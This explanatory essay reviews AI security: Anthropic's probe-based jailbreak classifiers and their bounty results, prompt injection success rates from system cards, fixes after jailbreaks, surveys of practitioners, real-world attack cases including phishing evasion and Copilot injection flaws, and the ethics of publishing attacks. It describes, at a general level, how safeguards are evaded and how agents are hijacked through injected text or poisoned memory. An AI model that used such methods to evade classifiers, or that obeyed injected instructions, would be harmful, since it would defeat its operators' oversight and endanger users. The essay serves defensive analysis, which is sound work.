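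The new system reads the request and the reply together, in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a linear classifier like the early spam filters, which scores numbers that the chatbot computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already computed those numbers. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

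If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange as well. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero, a reply continues when the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, because the weighted scores add up to 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. The probe can therefore be fairly sensitive without annoying many users. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

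Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs. The table gives the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
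| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the original. This makes the safeguard much easier to run on every conversation.

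The gain in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from very few successful attacks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different chatbots, and the questions and prizes changed between some of the tests.

Test results also depend on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding one. That is a good result, but similar testing had missed weaknesses in the earlier design.

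Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop doesn't come from the new design, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design has a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the table. The original 0.38% was also a rough estimate from a small sample.

Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate the chatbot's internal numbers than its output. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for images failed, which is a reason to doubt this. But customers of a commercial service can't see the internal numbers or calculate gradients from them. A probe also partly avoids the limits that Ball and colleagues proved for weaker filters, because it uses the model's own computation.

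### Repairs after a jailbreak

A company that hosts its own model can fix a weakness after somebody reports it. In 2026 a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls. When the model returned in July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This figure covers one known attack, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block other attacks.

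Repairs also depend on somebody reporting the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which stands to benefit from better reporting. A bounty programme solves part of the problem by inviting people to attack a service and paying them for what they find.

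### Prompt injection rates in system cards

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives separate attack success rates for different uses. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 cases out of 14, so the test may have been small.

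Repeated attempts add up even at a much lower rate. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Repeated attempts on the same task often aren't independent. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks are always vulnerable and the other 99% never are. An attacker who picks a task at random then has a 1% chance of success, whether they try that task once or 100 times. The Opus 4.6 results lie between this case and full independence. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts, but in more than a fifth of the cases none did.

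An attacker may also not care which user the attack works on. If 10,000 people's agents read a web page with an injection that works 1% of the time, an average of 100 of them will follow it, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Later cards report lower rates. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. On a broader test from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If those attempts were independent, attackers given 100 would succeed about 13% of the time.

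Comparisons across cards can be misleading. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding tasks, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had scored zero on coding. The higher rates since then could reflect a change in the attacks as easily as a weaker model. If the 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of tasks in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack.

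Anthropic now uses outside attackers as well as its own, and its June 2026 card includes a section on a live bug bounty for prompt injection across several products. Its tests of the Claude browser extension use an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Anthropic reports results for the model alone, the model with the old safeguards, and the model with the improved safeguards. Few published tests separate the effects of the model and the safeguards this clearly.

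### How much of the improvement comes from research

The test with 10,000 prompts is the most direct evidence on jailbreaks. It used the same attacks on the same chatbot with and without Constitutional Classifiers, so the classifiers must have caused the fall in the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. A published method made a commercial model much harder to break, at least against those attacks.

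The 40-fold difference in AISI's tests is harder to explain, because several things changed between the two models. AISI credits new layers of protection at several companies, including OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment (a training method), Constitutional Classifiers, and greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

OpenAI describes a similar set of layers. It trains its models to refuse, runs classifiers on the service and looks for misuse afterwards. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's probes, and used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks. It then used new training techniques for its Astra model, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence for the training, but OpenAI chose the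 tests and says it also repaired weaknesses that internal and external testers found in Astra.

Some of these methods come from earlier academic work. Cunningham and colleagues trace their probes to work from 2016, and Sharma and colleagues took automated red teaming from a 2022 paper. Adding a detector to catch attacks is an even older idea. It seems to work better for language model services than it did for images, partly because the attacker can't see inside the detector and the company can retrain it.

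Much of the decisive work, though, took place inside the companies. Anthropic's staff designed the classifiers, tested them on the company's own traffic and then published them, and the successor appeared at ICLR as *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It therefore makes little sense to credit either research or engineering alone. It is more useful to ask why one company's service costs $58 to break and another's more than $14,000, when both companies can read the same papers.

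AISI and Davies both think the answer is mostly the effort and money spent on building, testing and running defences. FAR.AI adds in its leaderboard announcement that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that the defences are publicly described and already running at other companies. If that is right, the weakest services would gain more from adopting existing defences than from new research. Those defences wouldn't fix the weaknesses that AISI's experts still find in the strongest services.

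Improvements in general ability don't seem to explain much of the gain against misuse. AISI compared models' general ability with how well they resisted attacks in its Agent Security Challenge, a large public competition to break AI agents. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). The models had different safeguards, so the comparison can't rule out that greater ability would help if everything else stayed the same. A more capable model can also be easier to misuse if it understands a language that its filter doesn't. Newer models aren't always an improvement, either. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

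For prompt injection, more of the improvement probably comes from the model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong filters for biology and hacking. On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded 2.8% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5, so those filters evidently made little difference. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety was in resisting prompt injection. This could come from training against injections or from a better general understanding of whose instructions to follow, and the published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

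Monitoring and account bans can't explain most of the measured gains, because many of the tests left them out. Anthropic's public demonstration had neither, and OpenAI switched off some enforcement for AISI. In normal use, monitoring and bans add protection that these figures don't include. Someone who needs hundreds of attempts to find a jailbreak may lose several accounts, and OpenAI has trained Astra to respond more cautiously to users it has flagged as high risk. Bans do much less against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

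Companies can also control who gets a model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, to organisations that apply and pass a check, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This lets the company set stricter filters for the public without blocking every biologist and security researcher. It is ordinary customer vetting and does not draw on adversarial machine learning.

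## What practitioners report and what real attackers do

AISI's testers, whose job was to attack the systems, broke every one they tried. It is much harder to find out how often real attackers target an ordinary company's model. Researchers have surveyed the people who build models and collected publicly known cases. The results suggest that most attackers use methods that take less effort than those in research papers, though surveys and case collections both miss an unknown number of attacks.

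### Interviews from before the chatbots

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed a developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Most of the organisations were large and in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which is also almost nine in ten. Five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it.

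When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many who chose poisoning were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Many analysts wrongly assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already secure against adversarial attacks.

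The sample included no startups and many security companies, so these organisations were probably better prepared than most. The interviews are also dated, because they took place before companies connected chatbots to their email and files.

### How many practitioners have met an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, used an anonymous online survey to ask 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of their descriptions had little to do with adversarial machine learning. Six described data breaches, four ordinary attacks such as hackers using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave no usable detail.

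That leaves five people (3.6%) who described attacks on machine learning. One said that workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels. Another said that users had spammed a job-search system to improve their chances. Two described errors by self-driving vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Even in a random sample, five cases out of 139 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%.

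*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), the same group's survey of 271 practitioners, reports that 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion and 34.6% gave enough for black-box evasion. These figures measure exposure, since nobody tried the attacks. Almost half of the respondents fine-tuned third-party models and could therefore inherit a planted backdoor.

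Companies tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or as many as they liked. About 37% of respondents allowed none, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Fewer than 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of 11 published black-box attacks needed. About a quarter of the companies still allowed enough queries for an attack that takes 1,000. Respondents who knew more about AI security didn't give outsiders any less access.

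Newer surveys add little about attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. Such a process could be a full red-team test or a form that the vendor fills in. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks. With so few people, this is very weak evidence. Only one of the six comparisons, on the effect of a background in privacy, would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

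All of these people chose to take part, which can bias the results in either direction. For the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities for practitioners, including one for ART, whose members presumably worry about attacks more than most. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never been exposed to the topic or didn't find it relevant. One declined because of confidentiality. The participants' answers can show that a type of attack happens, and why people do or don't worry about it, but they can't give a reliable rate for all companies.

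### Who uses the defences and toolkits

The surveys give little information about how many companies use adversarial training or a toolkit such as ART. In the 2020 interviews, three of 25 organisations said they secured their machine learning systems at all. The 2022 survey counted defences, but its list included general measures such as documentation and incident response plans. Respondents had more defences if they knew the field, had already encountered an attack or expected one.

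Public activity on GitHub, where most of the toolkits are hosted, gives a rough idea of interest. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools on 21 January 2026. Only five, including ART, had received a code change in the previous 180 days. They estimate that half of such projects become inactive within about three and a half years. Some later become active again. TextAttack, for example, counted as inactive in January but had a new release in August.

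ART gained 837 GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) in 2025, up from 614 in 2019. Over the same period, CleverHans's yearly gain fell from 972 to 221. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that stars don't measure industrial adoption, since a company can use a tool privately for years. For language models, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) names PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted test kits. It also argues that technical complexity keeps non-specialists away from the older kind of framework.

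### Attackers who don't compute gradients

At a research seminar in July 2022, Grosse presented survey results under the title "Why do so?". The discussion led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), a paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies, including Meta and Norton. They argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, while researchers mostly study sophisticated ones.

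The best-known evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues comes from phishing. Some security companies detect fake login pages by checking whether a page looks like a well-known brand's site. The researchers examined 100 phishing pages that had evaded a detector of this kind. The criminals had used tricks such as blurring, cropping or stretching the brand's logo, which require no knowledge of the model.

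A phisher can put up several versions of a page and keep the ones that nobody blocks, which is easier than looking for the smallest change that fools the detector. But the page also has to fool a person, a constraint that perturbation budgets don't account for. In *Do Users Fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed people pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages fooled most participants, while others were easy to recognise as fakes.

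So criminals do evade machine learning models, but without the mathematics. The same seems to be true of software that watches a network for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese's finding of no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade such a system. Both conclusions call for caution, because an altered file or web page doesn't reveal whether the attacker worked out the changes on a private copy of the model or guessed them.

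### Public cases

Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020 that researchers register new attacks in a shared catalogue, like the one MITRE, a US nonprofit, keeps for ordinary hacking. MITRE now has one for AI, called ATLAS. By 2026 it listed 84 techniques and 32 mitigations, according to Talluri. It also includes case studies of attacks on real systems, in a broad sense of "real".

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews eight cases, most of them from ATLAS.

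| Case | What happened | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office | Stolen photos and deepfakes passed a face recognition check | Criminals, who obtained $77 million |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | A competitor, which disputed the account |
| Cylance antivirus | Harmless text added to malware made the product accept it | Outsiders who told the company |
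| Proofpoint spam filter | Data in email headers helped outsiders copy the model and evade it | Outsiders who told the company |
| Face recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Outsiders who found the leak |
| Patterned hat | A printed patch stopped a system from recognising the wearer | Academics |
| Voice identification | A sound played during speech made a system accept the wrong person | Academics |
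| Machine translation | Queries to a commercial service let outsiders train an imitation | Academics |

Only the tax fraud clearly involved criminals taking money. The selection probably makes crime look rarer than it is, because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay. Apruzzese and colleagues consider these simple attacks typical.

AI assistants have since made attacks easier to write, because an attacker can put the instructions in plain English. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent flaws, including EchoLeak, Reprompt and ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot products. Such flaws can let an outsider extract data that the assistant can read. Each of the listed flaws has an entry in the public database of software vulnerabilities, but an entry only shows that someone reported the flaw,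 not that an attacker used it.

Microsoft's security response centre calls indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). The centre recommends separating untrusted text from instructions, blocking the routes data could leave by, and using several layers of defence.

Pustozerova and colleagues, one of whom works at that centre, still describe documented incidents as relatively few. They say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with software suppliers, and that sophisticated attacks on models haven't yet appeared on a large scale. This and the centre's statement can both be true if prompt injection is common among attacks on AI but attacks on AI are a small share of all hacking. However, the studies they cite for attackers' preferences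 date from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer companies had agents worth attacking.

### Why the records undercount

Victims often don't know they have been attacked. Fraud detectors and spam filters make mistakes every day, and a successful evasion looks like another mistake. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate how detectable attacks were on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested people were guessing, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

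Companies that do notice an attack may keep quiet to protect their reputation or their customers' data. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues write in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that little is publicly known about real-world attacks. They add that researchers may not publish some studies because of confidentiality.

Attacks on agents are even harder to reconstruct. An attacker might plant text in an agent's memory that takes effect months later, after the agent has called dozens of tools and exchanged messages with other agents. An investigator would need a record of all this. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a slow attack could take longer than that, and the Act doesn't specifically require the logs to cover tool calls or changes to memory. The EU has also postponed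 its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Researchers have proposed common formats for reporting attacks on AI, such as the taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), but Pustozerova and colleagues say agents still have no security reporting standard.

A rising total in an incident database does not show that attacks are increasing. The OECD's monitor, for example, tracks accidents and hazards as well as attacks.

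### Managing the risk without a robust model

If attackers take the easiest route, a company may gain more by closing it than by hardening its model, and Raff and colleagues argue that this is true of most businesses. For example, the Chinese tax office used face recognition to decide who could submit an invoice, and attackers got past it with deepfakes. A more robust model might have caught some of them. Raff and colleagues would rather have people register in person and sign their invoices with a cryptographic key, which would make even a perfect deepfake useless.

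They support the argument with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others. If all errors are equally costly, the two models break even when

z = p × A

Suppose an ordinary model with 95% accuracy receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of which are attacks. It gets all 100 attacks wrong, plus 5% of the other 9,900 inputs, making 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy makes the same number, so it makes fewer errors than the ordinary model only if its accuracy is less than 0.95 percentage points lower. Robust image classifiers usually lose much more accuracy than that.

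The savings from the robust model also have to cover its extra training cost. Suppose the model reaches 94.5% accuracy, which saves 45 errors per 10,000 inputs. If each error costs $10 and robust training cost an extra $100,000, the company recovers the money after about 2.2 million inputs. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That estimate looks too high for standard adversarial training, which takes roughly eight or nine times as much, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

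It depends far more on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model in this example breaks even at an accuracy of only 86.3%. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but probably not if a fraudster has already moved the money abroad. The result also depends heavily on p, which few companies know. Raff and colleagues suggest having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions, which would at least put an upper limit on p.

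Other changes to the system can make attacks harder. A company can require a credit card to query the model, return only "match" or "no match" instead of a score, or retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label so that later tampering can be detected.

A signature doesn't help if the attacker published the poisoned text before the company collected it. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, partly because an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. Souly's experiments with 250 documents make that hard to defend for language models. But the best results against prompt injection support the general argument, because designs such as CaMeL limit what an agent can do without changing the model.

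### When the model itself has to be robust

A company can't limit queries to a model that runs on its customers' computers. Cylance sold its antivirus product to home users, so anyone could take it apart and find out which text it treated as a sign of a harmless file. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in such cases, and Cylance reportedly used it as part of its fix. The same applies once a thief has stolen a model or its training data, because changing the access rules can't undo the theft.

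They also recommend robust models, along with the other measures, for targets worth a great deal of effort to attack, such as governments, which face attacks from other states, banks, and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They expect the need to grow elsewhere too, because as companies close the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left.

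Keeping a model's details secret provides some protection. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. But a 33% success rate is still high enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

### Whether publishing attacks helps attackers

Criminals can download ART as easily as anyone else, and a working toolkit saves them from implementing the mathematics themselves. The argument for withholding an attack is strongest when nobody can fix the weakness it exploits. A developer can't recall model weights that people have downloaded, and an attack that transfers between models may work on products whose makers have never heard of it.

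The main argument for publishing is that access to the papers, and often the code, let outsiders show that many defences failed. Pustozerova and colleagues credit research on older AI systems with uncovering weaknesses and making adaptive attacks a standard part of AI security testing. Secrecy wouldn't have done much to stop the phishers, because people can think of blurring a logo without reading research.

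Published research protects a product only if the product's maker acts on it. Lowd and Meek published the good word attack on spam filters in 2005, and a version of it worked against Cylance's product years later.

Researchers who find a flaw in a live product usually tell the company and give it time to respond before publishing, as Carlini's team did with its method for copying a model's last layer. This works less well for a weakness that many models share, because it isn't clear whom to tell. How to determine whether a vulnerability generalises is an open research question, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. They also warn that detailed incident reports could leak private data, and that attackers might target the systems that store the reports.

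There is little direct evidence that criminals use the toolkits. Nobody linked a toolkit to any of the five attacks in the 2022 survey or the eight cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed. This is only weak evidence that criminals don't use them, since victims rarely find out what software an attacker used. Still, the known crimes needed nothing as elaborate as ART, while people testing defences need it regularly. Publishing attacks on research models has therefore probably helped defenders more than attackers. A working attack on a live service is more dangerous to publish, at least until the company has fixed the problem. Withholding the code offers less protection than it used to, because AI agents can now devise strong attacks themselves.
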